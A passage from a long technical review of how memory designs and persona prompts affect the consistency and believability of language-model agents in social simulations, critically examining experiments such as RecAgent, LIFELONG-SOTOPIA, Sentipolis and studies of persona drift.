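Here *β* and *δ* are constants, and *x* is one of the two scores, which therefore counts twice. Wang and colleagues seem to swap the labels for the two scores between parts of the paper, so it is hard to be sure which score *x* is. The difference affects how likely an agent is to forget an old grievance. If a memory has an importance of 0.9 and a recency of 0.1, and *β* is 2 and *δ* is 0.3 (values chosen only for illustration), the probability of forgetting it is about 60% if *x* is importance and 85% if *x* is recency. Under either reading, a memory that is both important and recent is the least likely to be forgotten.

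When an agent acts, the program gives it everything in the short-term store, plus long-term memories whose embeddings are similar to that of the current situation. RecAgent thus combines retrieval with something close to a window of recent memories.

The published prompt for David's reaction to the film also shows that a stored interpretation can depart from a persona. His profile describes him as enjoying science fiction and comedy, but the same prompt adds that watching *The Neon Bible* "aligns with his interest in drama films", which the description of his tastes doesn't mention. Whichever step produced that sentence, David now reacts to the film as somebody who likes dramas.

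### What the ablation measured

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 agent behaviours, such as choosing a film, chatting with a friend or writing a post. For each one, they extracted the memories that the full system would supply, then repeated this with the short-term store, the long-term store or reflection removed. Three human annotators rated how informative the memories were and how relevant they were to the behaviour, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

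| Version | Informativeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 4.42 | 4.09 |
| Without the short-term store | 4.09 | 4.02 |
| Without the long-term store | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| Without reflection | 4.40 | 3.63 |

Removing the short-term store mainly reduced informativeness, while removing the long-term store or reflection mainly reduced relevance. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the program retrieves everything in the short-term store, which gives a varied picture of the agent's recent life, but picks long-term memories because they resemble the situation. This fits how the two stores work, and it fits the otherwise surprising informativeness score of 4.55 for the agent without a long-term store. That agent had less text to draw on, so its score should have fallen if annotators had simply rewarded longer extracts, but it rose slightly.

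The sample is too small to support much more than this. With 15 cases and three annotators, each average is based on 45 ratings, and the drop of 0.33 in informativeness equals one point less on 15 of them. The ratings are also not independent, because all three annotators judged the same cases. Relevance was lower without reflection (3.63) than without the entire long-term store (3.75), which seems odd because removing the store removes its reflections too. Perhaps unprocessed long-term memories are worse than none, but a gap of 0.12 could easily be chance, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test.

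A more basic limitation is that the annotators judged only the memories that would go into the prompt, not what the agents did with them. An agent might ignore an excellent selection, or behave sensibly with a poor one because its profile contains enough information. The experiment therefore shows how the two stores differ in what they supply, but not whether an agent without one of them would act less consistently.

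In a related test, people and agents did the same memory tasks, and annotators compared the results without knowing who had produced them. The annotators preferred the model's compressed observations to the human ones in 93% of comparisons. For reflection, they preferred the human version in 42% of comparisons and the agent's in 37%, and judged most of the rest equal. Wang and colleagues count the ties in the agent's favour and describe the result as human-level performance, which is generous for the step that produces an agent's most lasting conclusions about itself.

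### From retrieved memories to behaviour

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues studied behaviour with the memory intact. They gave agents the film histories of 20 real users and asked them to pick which one of six films the user had later watched. The agents were right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for people doing the same task and 25% for RecSim, an older simulator from Google. Annotators also compared sequences of ten films that agents chose with the ten that the real users watched next. Judging by the user's earlier preferences, they preferred the agent's sequence in 63% of comparisons and the real one in 37%. People evidently depart from their earlier tastes more than an observer expects, so a high rating for consistency doesn't mean that an agent has behaved as the person would.

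In another experiment, Wang and colleagues split a simulation into two branches after five rounds and, in one branch, edited the tastes in some agents' profiles without changing their memories. In the edited branch, David, who had been recommending science-fiction thrillers to his friends, asked them for family-friendly or romantic films, even though his memory still recorded that he had enjoyed science fiction. These are a few selected conversations after a short history, but they suggest that the profile in the prompt can easily outweigh an agent's memory on questions of taste.

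Some later work has measured behaviour with memory removed. *PersonaForge* (2026) simulates people using an AI system and gives each of them a connected memory, a background from which their needs arise. When components were removed one at a time, only removing the memory had several significant effects. It changed how gradually the simulated users revealed what they wanted and how varied their vocabulary was, with standardised differences of about 0.3, which is usually considered small. *MemoryForge* (2026) generates a whole life of memories for a persona at three levels of detail: summaries of long periods, habitual events and specific experiences. The summaries of long periods mattered especially for persona consistency. In both papers the designers supplied the memories, whereas RecAgent's agents accumulate theirs by watching films and talking to each other.

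*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a society of agents that ran for 52 simulated weeks without its layered memory, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. No agents died and there were no health warnings. The paper says that any claim about behaviour would need a matched comparison with the memory on, which it leaves for future work.

### The decline after 15 rounds

Wang and colleagues also ran 20 agents for longer and had their believability rated after 5, 10 and 15 rounds. After 15 rounds, the average rating had dropped below 4 out of 5. The researchers suspect that the agents had stored too much by then, which made it harder to retrieve the right information.

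This is a conjecture. More rounds mean more stored content, but also more conversations with other agents, more chances for an error to spread and a longer past that a new action can contradict. To isolate the effect of storage, one could stop at round 15 and compare agents with the same past but stores of different sizes. The paper's timing measurements show that total running time grew at an increasing rate over the rounds. Wang and colleagues again think accumulated information may be responsible, but running time does not measure how well the agents behave.

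*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) offers some indirect support for their suspicion, since agents that remembered past episodes as 1,000-word summaries did worse than agents with 300-word summaries. But *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, describes another cause of the same decline. Once the history no longer fits the context window, retrieval by similarity returns disconnected anecdotes without their order or causes, and agents start to reinterpret earlier commitments. Later still, they write reflections on summaries of summaries. Deleting old memories should help if the problem is the volume of text, but it could make things worse if the problem is that memories arrive in fragments, because it might remove the event that explains the others.

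### TrendSim: a fixed profile and a changing state

RecAgent lets both stores change over time, whereas *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) keeps long-term memory constant. Its simulated users discuss a trending topic on social media for up to 16 hours while attackers post rumours, insults and comments meant to undermine trust in society. An agent's long-term memory is in effect its persona, a profile summarised from a real person's posts. Its short-term memory consists of its current emotion, its opinion about the topic and its degree of social confidence, meaning trust that society is just. A third level, flash memory, holds the agent's impression of what is on the screen.

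When an agent reads a malicious comment, the model forms an impression of it, chooses an action and then updates the short-term state, lowering the agent's confidence. By the next interaction, a new impression has replaced the old one, and the comment is lost unless the update worked it into the agent's opinion. The lower confidence remains. This is a compact way to give an agent a lasting mood, but the agent can stay suspicious without any record of who or what made it suspicious.

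Zhang and colleagues had language models score how well the agents' behaviour and psychological state fitted their profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. TrendSim's agents, which ran on GLM-3-turbo, averaged 0.915 for behaviour and 0.826 for psychology. GLM-4, simply prompted to play the same users, averaged 0.916 and 0.824. The similar scores might mean that TrendSim's architecture made up for a weaker model, or that a profile in the prompt is enough to score well on such a test. Testing TrendSim with one level of memory removed could have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison does not include such a version.

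### Sentipolis: feelings that carry over

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) begin *Sentipolis* with a failure they call emotional amnesia, in which two agents have a bitter argument and then chat as if nothing had happened when they next meet. Sentipolis adds an emotional state to the 25-agent Smallville architecture. Three numbers between −1 and 1 represent how pleasant an agent's mood is, how energised it is and how much in control it feels.

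The program updates these numbers quickly during a conversation and more slowly during reflection, when the agent also draws on older memories. Between updates they decay towards neutral with a half-life of two hours:

**s**(*t* + Δ*t*) = **s**(*t*) × 2^(−Δ*t*/*T*)

where **s** is the set of three numbers and *T* is the half-life. If Emil's denial left Rosa with a displeasure of −0.8, it would be −0.4 two hours later and about −0.01 after twelve. The feeling itself is thus a short-term memory. But the program also stores each event with a tag recording its emotional effect, so retrieving the quarrel next week can bring the anger back with it. To make the numbers usable in a prompt, the program matches them to emotion labels from human data, and the model turns the label into a short description suited to the agent's character and memories.

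Fu and colleagues compared this system with the original Smallville design over 12 simulated hours, using three language models as judges. With GPT-5.2, scores for emotional continuity more than doubled under every judge, and believability rose by 35 to 85%. With GPT-4o-mini, continuity also rose strongly, but believability fell by 7 to 26%. They suggest that the smaller model treated descriptions of the agent's feelings as instructions to exaggerate them. With Grok-4.1-fast, believability improved, while continuity rose under two judges and fell slightly under the third.

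Unlike TrendSim, Sentipolis includes an ablation. Fu and colleagues removed four components in turn from a version running on Kimi-K2-0905, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only judge. Continuity fell by 1.72 points out of 10 when emotions no longer entered memory and the prompt, and by 1.94 when the prompt gave emotions as raw numbers without a description. Removing emotional decay left continuity almost unchanged but lowered believability by 1.22 points, which makes sense if people find it strange when somebody stays furious all day. Empathy was slightly higher in each of the four reduced versions than in the full system.

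All four of these versions had both a short-term and a long-term store. The first removed emotion from both the stored memories and the current prompt, so either change could have caused the loss of continuity. The simulation covered only one day, so it could not show whether a tagged memory revives a feeling after a week.

Emotional tags can also lead an agent to recall the wrong event. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, searched a bank of 8,030 short texts for particular experiences. When the search used only emotional similarity, it returned a memory with the correct emotion for 28.7% of queries but the correct event for only 4.4%. A search by factual content found the correct event for 71.6%, and adding emotional similarity raised this only to 72.2%. Sentipolis does not search by emotion alone, so its errors should be rarer. Still, an agent that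 recalls its anger correctly but attaches it to the wrong quarrel could be consistently hostile to the wrong neighbour.

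## LIFELONG-SOTOPIA: whole transcripts against summaries over forty episodes

In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (June 2025), Hitesh Goel and Hao Zhu compared what agents did with two kinds of memory, whereas RecAgent's annotators rated the memories an agent would have read before acting. Each agent met the same partner forty times. In one condition its prompt contained the transcript of every earlier meeting, and in the other a short summary of each.

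The benchmark builds on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an environment for role-played conversations. Two language models play characters who share a situation but have private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, which one of them wants to keep and the other wants to share. At each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical or leave. SOTOPIA's episodes are independent, so its characters never refer to earlier ones.

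### Forty meetings and two kinds of memory

Goel and Zhu took 40 characters and 90 relationships from SOTOPIA. The relationships range from strangers to romantic partners and family members. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios modelled on SOTOPIA's, and after a manual check there were 41 for each type of relationship. For each pair of characters, the program draws 40 scenarios that suit their relationship and plays them in random order.

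Some of these episodes happen to be related to earlier ones, while others are not. For example, one character may have to ask the other for charitable donations in several episodes, each for a different cause, and someone who has already given may be reluctant to give again.

With whole transcripts, the prompt for episode *n* contains all *n* − 1 earlier interactions, including their scenarios and the character's goals in each. It also includes an instruction for the agent to look for anything useful in this history, which the program does not filter.

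With summary memory, a text of about 200 to 300 words replaces each transcript. It covers what happened, any negotiation techniques that either character used, and anything new about the other character, such as likes, dislikes and habits. By the fortieth episode the prompt contains 39 summaries, or roughly 7,800 to 11,700 words. This memory therefore also grows with every episode, though more slowly than one made of whole transcripts, and it never drops an old episode.

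The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1, all released in 2024. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 could read 128,000 tokens at once, and Gemini-1.5 could read a million. The complete set of transcripts fit within these limits without being cut, so any trouble with the transcripts came from how the models used them.

### How a small fault can cost five points

GPT-4 scored each character from 0 to 10 on believability and goal completion. Goel and Zhu noticed that it scored believability too generously and overlooked obvious problems, mostly late in a chain of episodes, when the context was long. They therefore turned the failures they had seen into an eight-item checklist and had GPT-4 mark each item as passed or failed.

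To check these marks, LIFELONG-SOTOPIA had one human annotator judge a shuffled set of 50 episodes that had passed each item and 50 that had failed it. The table shows how often the annotator disagreed with the marks.

| What the character should do | Passes disputed (of 50) | Failures disputed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid repeating the same sentence or sentiment | 2 | 8 |
| Keep to its own traits and not imitate the other character | 7 | 6 |
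| Pursue its own goal in the present scenario | 2 | 13 |
| Leave soon after reaching the goal | 14 | 8 |
| Avoid reciting its private goal word for word | 17 | 2 |
| Avoid stalling | 11 | 5 |
| Respond to what the other character says | 1 | 13 |
| Open the conversation in a way that fits the present scenario | 3 | 17 |

GPT-4 and the annotator agreed on 78 to 90% of the episodes, depending on the item. That is respectable for a judge, but the scoring rule makes the remaining errors expensive:

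believability = max(initial score − 5 × number of failed items, 0)

Suppose Rosa persuades Emil to lend her his saw in a natural conversation that GPT-4 rates at 9. If she thanks him three times in similar words, she fails one item and her score drops to 4. If she also chats for several turns after he has agreed, she fails a second item, and 9 − 10 = −1, so she gets 0. An agent that had forgotten who it was and failed all eight items would also get 0.

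The penalty makes averages hard to interpret. If every episode starts at 9 and half of them fail a single item, the average is 6.5. If the same half fail two items, the average is 4.5. A falling curve shows that lapses are becoming more common, but they may be minor. Some lapses also count twice, because the prompt for the initial score already includes an instruction to look for repetition and confused identity.

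The items about the current goal and the opening of the conversation are the most closely connected with mixing up past and present. The annotator rejected 13 and 17 of GPT-4's 50 failures on these items, so GPT-4 probably reported this confusion too often, but it missed many cases of recited goals. The instructions for the item about leaving promptly were contradictory, because GPT-4 had to give a 1 to an agent that stayed too long, although 1 meant a pass everywhere else. This may explain part of the disagreement on that item.

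Only one of the eight items directly concerns persona consistency. Most of the others are about conversational manners, and an agent can be faithful to its character and still outstay its welcome. The believability score therefore can't show by itself that a persona has drifted. (Personas can also drift within one long conversation, with no earlier episodes in the prompt at all.)

### The decline with whole transcripts

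With whole transcripts as memory, all three models became less believable as the episodes went on. GPT-4o declined the most, dropping steeply in the first few episodes, while Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1 declined more gradually. Goal completion also fell, and GPT-4o again did worst, followed by Llama-3.1 and then Gemini-1.5. The checklist penalty does not apply to goal completion, so it cannot have caused that decline.

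Goel and Zhu describe agents that imitated the other character's personality, pursued goals from earlier scenarios, or began a conversation by referring to a situation that was already over. Suppose an agent plays Rosa, who had to borrow Emil's saw in episode 12 and has to decline his dinner invitation in episode 13. If the agent confuses episodes, it might open episode 13 by talking about the saw. If it confuses goals, it might ignore the invitation and try to borrow something. If it confuses identities, it might invite Emil to dinner.

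The contents of the prompt make such mistakes easier to understand. By episode 40, an agent's prompt contains 39 old scenarios and 39 old goals, all once addressed to the same character, and only one current goal. The transcripts also contain as much of the partner's talk as the agent's own.

With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 stayed close to the maximum on both measures through all the ordinary episodes. Llama-3.1 still declined, though much less than with whole transcripts. The other five SOTOPIA measures, which include relationship quality and secret-keeping, changed little over the episodes.

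People also played the game, each with a language model as partner, and scored consistently well. Their scores didn't rise over time, which is unsurprising so close to the maximum, but they clearly used what had happened in earlier episodes. In episode 2, a model tried to persuade one player to watch its choice of film by offering pizza and promising that the player could choose the next night. When the two disagreed about a film again in episode 32, the player made the same offer and got their way. Another player, who needed to borrow $3,000, remembered that their friend was a graphic designer with a lot of drawing to do. The player offered to help with the drawings for a share of the earnings, and got $2,000 where the friend would usually have offered $500.

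The paper does not report how many people took part. The checklist slightly favours the human participants, because Goel and Zhu compiled it from mistakes that language models had made, and people may make mistakes that are not on it.

### Five scenarios that depend on the past

The ordinary episodes are a poor test of memory, as Goel and Zhu acknowledge, because an agent could do almost perfectly by treating each one as if it were the first. They therefore wrote five more scenarios that follow on from earlier ones and added them to the end of the chain.

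At a trivia night, for example, one friend wants the answer to an important question and the other, on the opposing team, wants to keep it secret. In an earlier episode their roles were reversed. In the other four, friends negotiate over who will drive on a road trip, whether to travel to Europe together and what to watch, and discuss why one has been neglecting the other for a new friend.

Believability held up in these scenarios, but goal completion fell sharply for every model using summaries. People kept their high scores. One person reminded the other character that they had given it hints at the earlier trivia night, and it revealed the answer. Another had learned in an earlier episode that a friend loved aerial silks performances, and won the friend back after they had grown distant by suggesting one.

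Goel and Zhu also ran GPT-4o on these five scenarios without any memory, ten times each. The table gives the average scores.

| Agent | Believability | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no memory | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemini-1.5, summaries | 8.55 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1, summaries | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2, summaries | 8.2 | 6.7 |

Summaries of the whole shared past raised GPT-4o's goal completion by one point, a small gain for scenarios written to require that past. One reason may be that the scenarios reveal some of the past even to an agent without memory. In the road-trip scenario, the agent's goal mentions that its friend was hesitant to drive last time, and the goal in the scenario about the neglected friend includes how the new friend became involved.

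It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to memory. The friends at the trivia night cannot both succeed, because one wants the answer revealed and the other wants it kept secret. If the models' averages cover both characters, near-perfect scores are impossible in such a scenario, however good the models' memory is. Human scores need not have this limit, because a person can win against a compliant model and the model's loss need not count toward the human average. One could test this by writing scenarios with equally opposed goals that do not depend on earlier episodes, and checking whether scores fall just as far.

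### Why the summaries helped

Goel and Zhu compared summaries with transcripts only on the ordinary episodes, which required no memory, so the summaries' higher scores may not mean that they are a better memory. On the five scenarios that did require memory, they tested only agents with summaries and agents with no memory. They don't report how an agent without memory performs on the ordinary episodes. If it had also scored close to the maximum, summaries would have had the advantage only because they harmed performance less than transcripts did, and the comparison would be little evidence of which helps an agent remember.

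The summaries also differed from the transcripts in several ways at once. They were shorter and left out most of the conversation, and the instructions for writing them did not ask for the old goals. They listed negotiation techniques and personal facts that an agent would otherwise have had to find in the transcripts. They were written as reports, so an agent was less likely to mistake them for part of the current conversation.

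Goel and Zhu tested two of these features with GPT-4o. Summaries of 300 words worked best, and those of 1,000 words did considerably more harm than those of 50. Irrelevant detail therefore seems to have cost more than missing detail. Leaving out the account of events, the negotiation techniques or the facts about the other character also lowered performance in the scenarios that depended on the past. But a longer summary adds both words and content, so this test can't show whether length alone does harm. (A later experiment on cooperation did hold the length of the prompt fixed.)

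GPT-4o's believability dropped steeply in the first few episodes, when the prompt contained only a few conversations and was far from filling the context window. This suggests that length does not fully explain the decline. Old goals, or earlier conversations formatted like the present one, could confuse the model from the second episode on.

The agents' earlier mistakes may also have caused later ones. An agent that repeats itself in episode 3 has that repetition in its prompt in episode 4, and language models tend to continue the patterns they are shown. A summary of episode 3 would record that the two friends agreed on a film and leave out that they said so five times. Chu and colleagues similarly found that leaving memories out reduced errors in the late dialogues in Smallville.

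This also means that the agents in the two conditions had different pasts. Those with transcripts had behaved worse in earlier episodes, so by episode 30 the history they read was longer and contained worse behaviour. A cleaner experiment would give the same 39 episodes to different agents as transcripts, transcripts without the old goals, or summaries, give a fourth group no history, and compare how they all play the fortieth.

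### When both kinds of memory describe the same past

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* They gave models the earlier episodes of a fixed script, either whole or as summaries, and asked factual questions about a character's identity, past events and changing relationships. One script was *Hamlet* with the names replaced, and the other was a new story written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

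The summaries had no clear advantage. For GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1, overall accuracy with the two kinds of memory differed by less than 2.5 percentage points on both scripts and was usually higher with whole episodes. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered 58% of the *Hamlet* questions correctly with whole episodes and 47% with summaries.

Fan and colleagues conclude that summaries fail to capture complex changes in relationships. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.4 on relationship questions about the new story with whole episodes and 62.7 with summaries, which fits this conclusion. But Llama-3.1-8B's average scores on relationship questions differed by no more than 2 points between whole episodes and summaries on both scripts, and summaries lowered its scores more on questions about events. Summarising therefore did not consistently lower scores more on relationship questions than on others.

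Answering questions about a script is easier than playing a part in that the model doesn't have to pursue a goal while it reads, and the text contains none of its own earlier mistakes. If whole transcripts are harmful in role-play but not in question answering, the model may have less trouble finding facts in a long text than keeping an old conversation from influencing the new one.

*Shachi* (2025) tested agents in the original SOTOPIA environment, where the history covers a single conversation. An agent with no memory had the lowest score for goal completion, 8.85, compared with 9.12 with the full history and 9.17 with a recent window of 20. Relationship scores rose as the history got shorter, from 3.79 with the full history to 3.90 with the window of 20 and 4.07 with a window of three. The paper attributes this to a full history keeping agents focused on their task, while a short one leaves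 them freer to respond to the other person. However, the differences are small and the agents had different architectures, so memory may not be the only cause.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1 are several generations behind the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the forty episodes with current ones. In *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, Luo (2026) calls the benchmark the closest predecessor of the paper's own work, but trains and tests agents on a new set of social coordination tasks. Luo also changes the model's parameters after each round of experience, so the paper doesn't compare transcripts with summaries.

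*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) is the closest newer comparison of whole transcripts and summaries. It tested agents on practical tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree on a refund in one episode, change the amount in the next and ask for the money in a third. Agents without memory almost never succeeded. On tasks where a fact changed, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with whole transcripts and 80 to 100% of the time with summaries. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only in customer support, succeeded every time with either.

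Whole transcripts were therefore at least as good as summaries here, although they cost more. But these histories were only four to six episodes long, and the earlier episodes did not give the agent a different role or a conflicting private goal. The models also sometimes failed to use facts in their prompts. When a customer-support task required several remembered facts at once, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded only 60% of the time, even though its prompt contained all of them.

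With whole transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of the refund tasks with changed amounts. When it failed, it quoted the correct amount from memory but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was the user's claim. Mishra and Mishra regard this as arguably correct behaviour. A low score for goal completion can therefore come from caution rather than forgetting. Similarly, an agent that won't press a friend on the opposing team for a trivia answer may still remember the previous game.

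Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, also studied agents pursuing goals over repeated social encounters. The agents had to work out the unspoken norms of five cultures, because the other character granted a request only if the agent respected those norms. After each encounter, the agent received a score for its conduct and wrote down general rules, such as presenting a business card with both hands. Before the next encounter, the program discarded the transcript and retrieved the rules from the two most similar earlier encounters. With this memory, small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters learned over repeated encounters and applied what they learned to different scenarios.

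Unlike the agents in the forty-episode chains, these agents were told how well they had done, and in the main experiments one of the two retrieved memories always came from the same scenario. Liu and colleagues also did not test whole transcripts. Their result suggests that even small models can benefit from a shared past when the relevant part has already been selected for them, a step that Goel and Zhu left to the agents.

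Newer models can still contradict earlier events. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive stories while a simulated player tried to skip ahead or get around established facts. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of the stories. Ordinary conversations should go better, since the player was deliberately difficult and a single confirmed conflict ended the story. But 20 turns is a very short history by current standards, and fitting all of it in the context window did not keep the stories consistent.

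## Keeping an assigned character through a long conversation

In the forty-episode chains, agents with many old transcripts in their prompts sometimes took on their partner's personality. Personas can also fade within a single conversation. The designer usually writes the persona once, in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave. The conversation grows while the description stays the same length. If Rosa's description has 100 words and each message between her and Emil has 50, the description makes up half of the prompt after two messages and less than 5% after forty. The model can still read the whole description, so this kind of fading differs from the loss of an old event that has dropped out of a recent window.

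### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question about what tourists do in London, and a short program calculated how likely the new answer was to be in French. Programs could check all 100 of their instructions this way, so nobody had to judge the answers.

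Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less within eight rounds. It also increasingly followed its partner's instruction, although it had never seen that instruction, only the partner's resulting behaviour.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. These weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share could shrink as the conversation grows. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model from the same family, the share stayed almost level while the agent was speaking and dropped sharply after each message from its partner. If the conversation's length were the only cause, the share would have fallen steadily no matter who was speaking.

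As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. They then raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, so that with *k* = 0.8 a share of 0.10 becomes 0.16. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Extra attention can therefore help, but this does not establish that the loss of attention caused the drift. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and in later rounds it helped more than the attention method.

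LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023, could read only 4,096 tokens at once. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports the same kind of decline even in dialogues far shorter than the models' context windows. The agents' personality traits moved away from the persona's and towards those of the same model without a persona, particularly when the dialogue had a practical goal.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that usual manner inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it played 275 roles. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the helpful Assistant that developers train models to be. But the models could drift away from the Assistant, mostly when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings.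 Coding and how-to questions kept them close to the Assistant. The subject of a conversation may therefore matter as well as its length, and Rosa may not always turn into a polite assistant if Emil comes to her in despair.

### What agents report about themselves and what others see

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured the same personas in two ways. Their agents played adults with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or had no persona. ADHD suited the experiment because clinicians have matching self-report and observer questionnaires for it, and because a restless, forgetful character differs from how a model usually behaves.

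Each agent described its working day in an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner, who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18 the agent filled in the questionnaire about itself. Three language models, which had not seen the persona, rated the agent from the conversation so far. The agents ran on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 36, where higher scores mean stronger symptoms.

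| Persona | Rated by | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | Agent itself | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong symptoms | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | Agent itself | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No persona | Agent itself | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| No persona | Observers | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but observer ratings of the strong and moderate personas fell. Agents with few symptoms stayed close to zero on both measures. The decline varied by model. The strong persona lost 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 4.8 with Llama 3.3 70B, but only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The moderate persona gained 0.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro.

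Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also wrote each persona in three forms: an ordinary description, a rewording of it, and ratings on a seven-point scale. The strong persona faded in all three, by 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7 points respectively.

The two measures can disagree because they require different things of the model. A questionnaire item about losing things directs the model to the line in its persona about misplaced items, and it only has to copy the answer. In conversation, the agent has to mention the lost keys or break off mid-thought without such a cue, while its partner asks a calm question that invites a calm answer. Similarly, Rosa could confirm at the hundredth message that she is plain-spoken, even if she had just told Emil that his bad soup was delicious.

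The observers' ratings matter more for social behaviour, because other agents respond to what an agent says and does and never see its questionnaire answers. The agents without a persona give a further reason to distrust self-reports, since they gave themselves about 15 points while observers gave them fewer than 2. But the stable self-reports do show that the models could still find and use the persona description, so they had more trouble acting on it than remembering it.

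Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention other explanations for the decline. The conversation may have moved to subjects where the symptoms were less likely to show, or the bland partner may have dampened them. The raters may also have judged longer texts differently, because each time they read the whole conversation so far. If they in effect averaged over the whole text, the decline was larger than it looks, because a fall from 15.3 to 14.0 would require the last six turns to score only about 11.4. Agreement between the raters also fell over the conversation, from 0.83 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

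### When only the conversation carries the persona

The reverse problem occurred in Paul, an always-on assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5. Scheduled messages regularly asked it to check whether anything needed doing. One day, after several of these checks, it answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetitive checks had gradually displaced the persona, but the failure did not recur in any of 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in place.

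A software fault caused this by putting the persona into the system prompt only on the first turn. On later turns, the agent had the whole conversation and the program's standard instructions but no description of Paul. Fraile Navarro then tested the effect of this fault. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as a third party, did not recognise that the user was addressing it, or gave the human the stock reply to an automated check. None of the 20 sessions failed when the program supplied the persona on every turn, compared with 37 of 40 when it did so only on the first. Sessions could fail after a single automated check, and fifteen checks did not make failure more likely.

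A full history could sometimes replace the missing description. In 20 sessions where the agent had just talked with a person and the conversation was rich in Paul's character, it never treated Paul as somebody else. Restoring the description also worked in all 10 sessions.

Correcting the agent in conversation was much less reliable. It brought back normal behaviour in 13 of 37 failed sessions, and even then the recovery could be superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. (He revised the scoring after coders disagreed about some answers, but the original scoring gave nearly the same contrast.)

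These agents behaved normally while identifying as Claude, whereas those in *Stable Personas* still described themselves correctly but behaved less and less like their personas. This would make sense if self-descriptions depend mainly on the system prompt and behaviour depends more on the recent conversation. That is a conjecture, since the two experiments used different models and tasks. In Paul's case, the standard instructions also included a rival identity, so the result might be weaker with an empty system prompt.

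### When to remind an agent, and of what

If the description is still in the prompt but has lost its influence, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Stable Personas*, tested when to do this and what the reminder should contain. The agents played students with strong or moderate ADHD telling a friend about their school day. The study ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, split evenly among GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B.

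The same four models rated the conversation after every four turns, on a scale from 0 to 54. This time they saw only the latest four turns, so longer text could not explain a decline in the ratings. The friend also had instructions to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, which limited changes of subject.

Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder. The first was a short instruction to remember the persona and let it show naturally. The second repeated the whole persona. For the third, a separate model compared the agent's latest ratings with its first ones, item by item, and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. An agent that had stopped fidgeting, for instance, might be instructed to show some restlessness in the current situation.

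The program added reminders to the prompt either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder stayed in the prompt for only one reply.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
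| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

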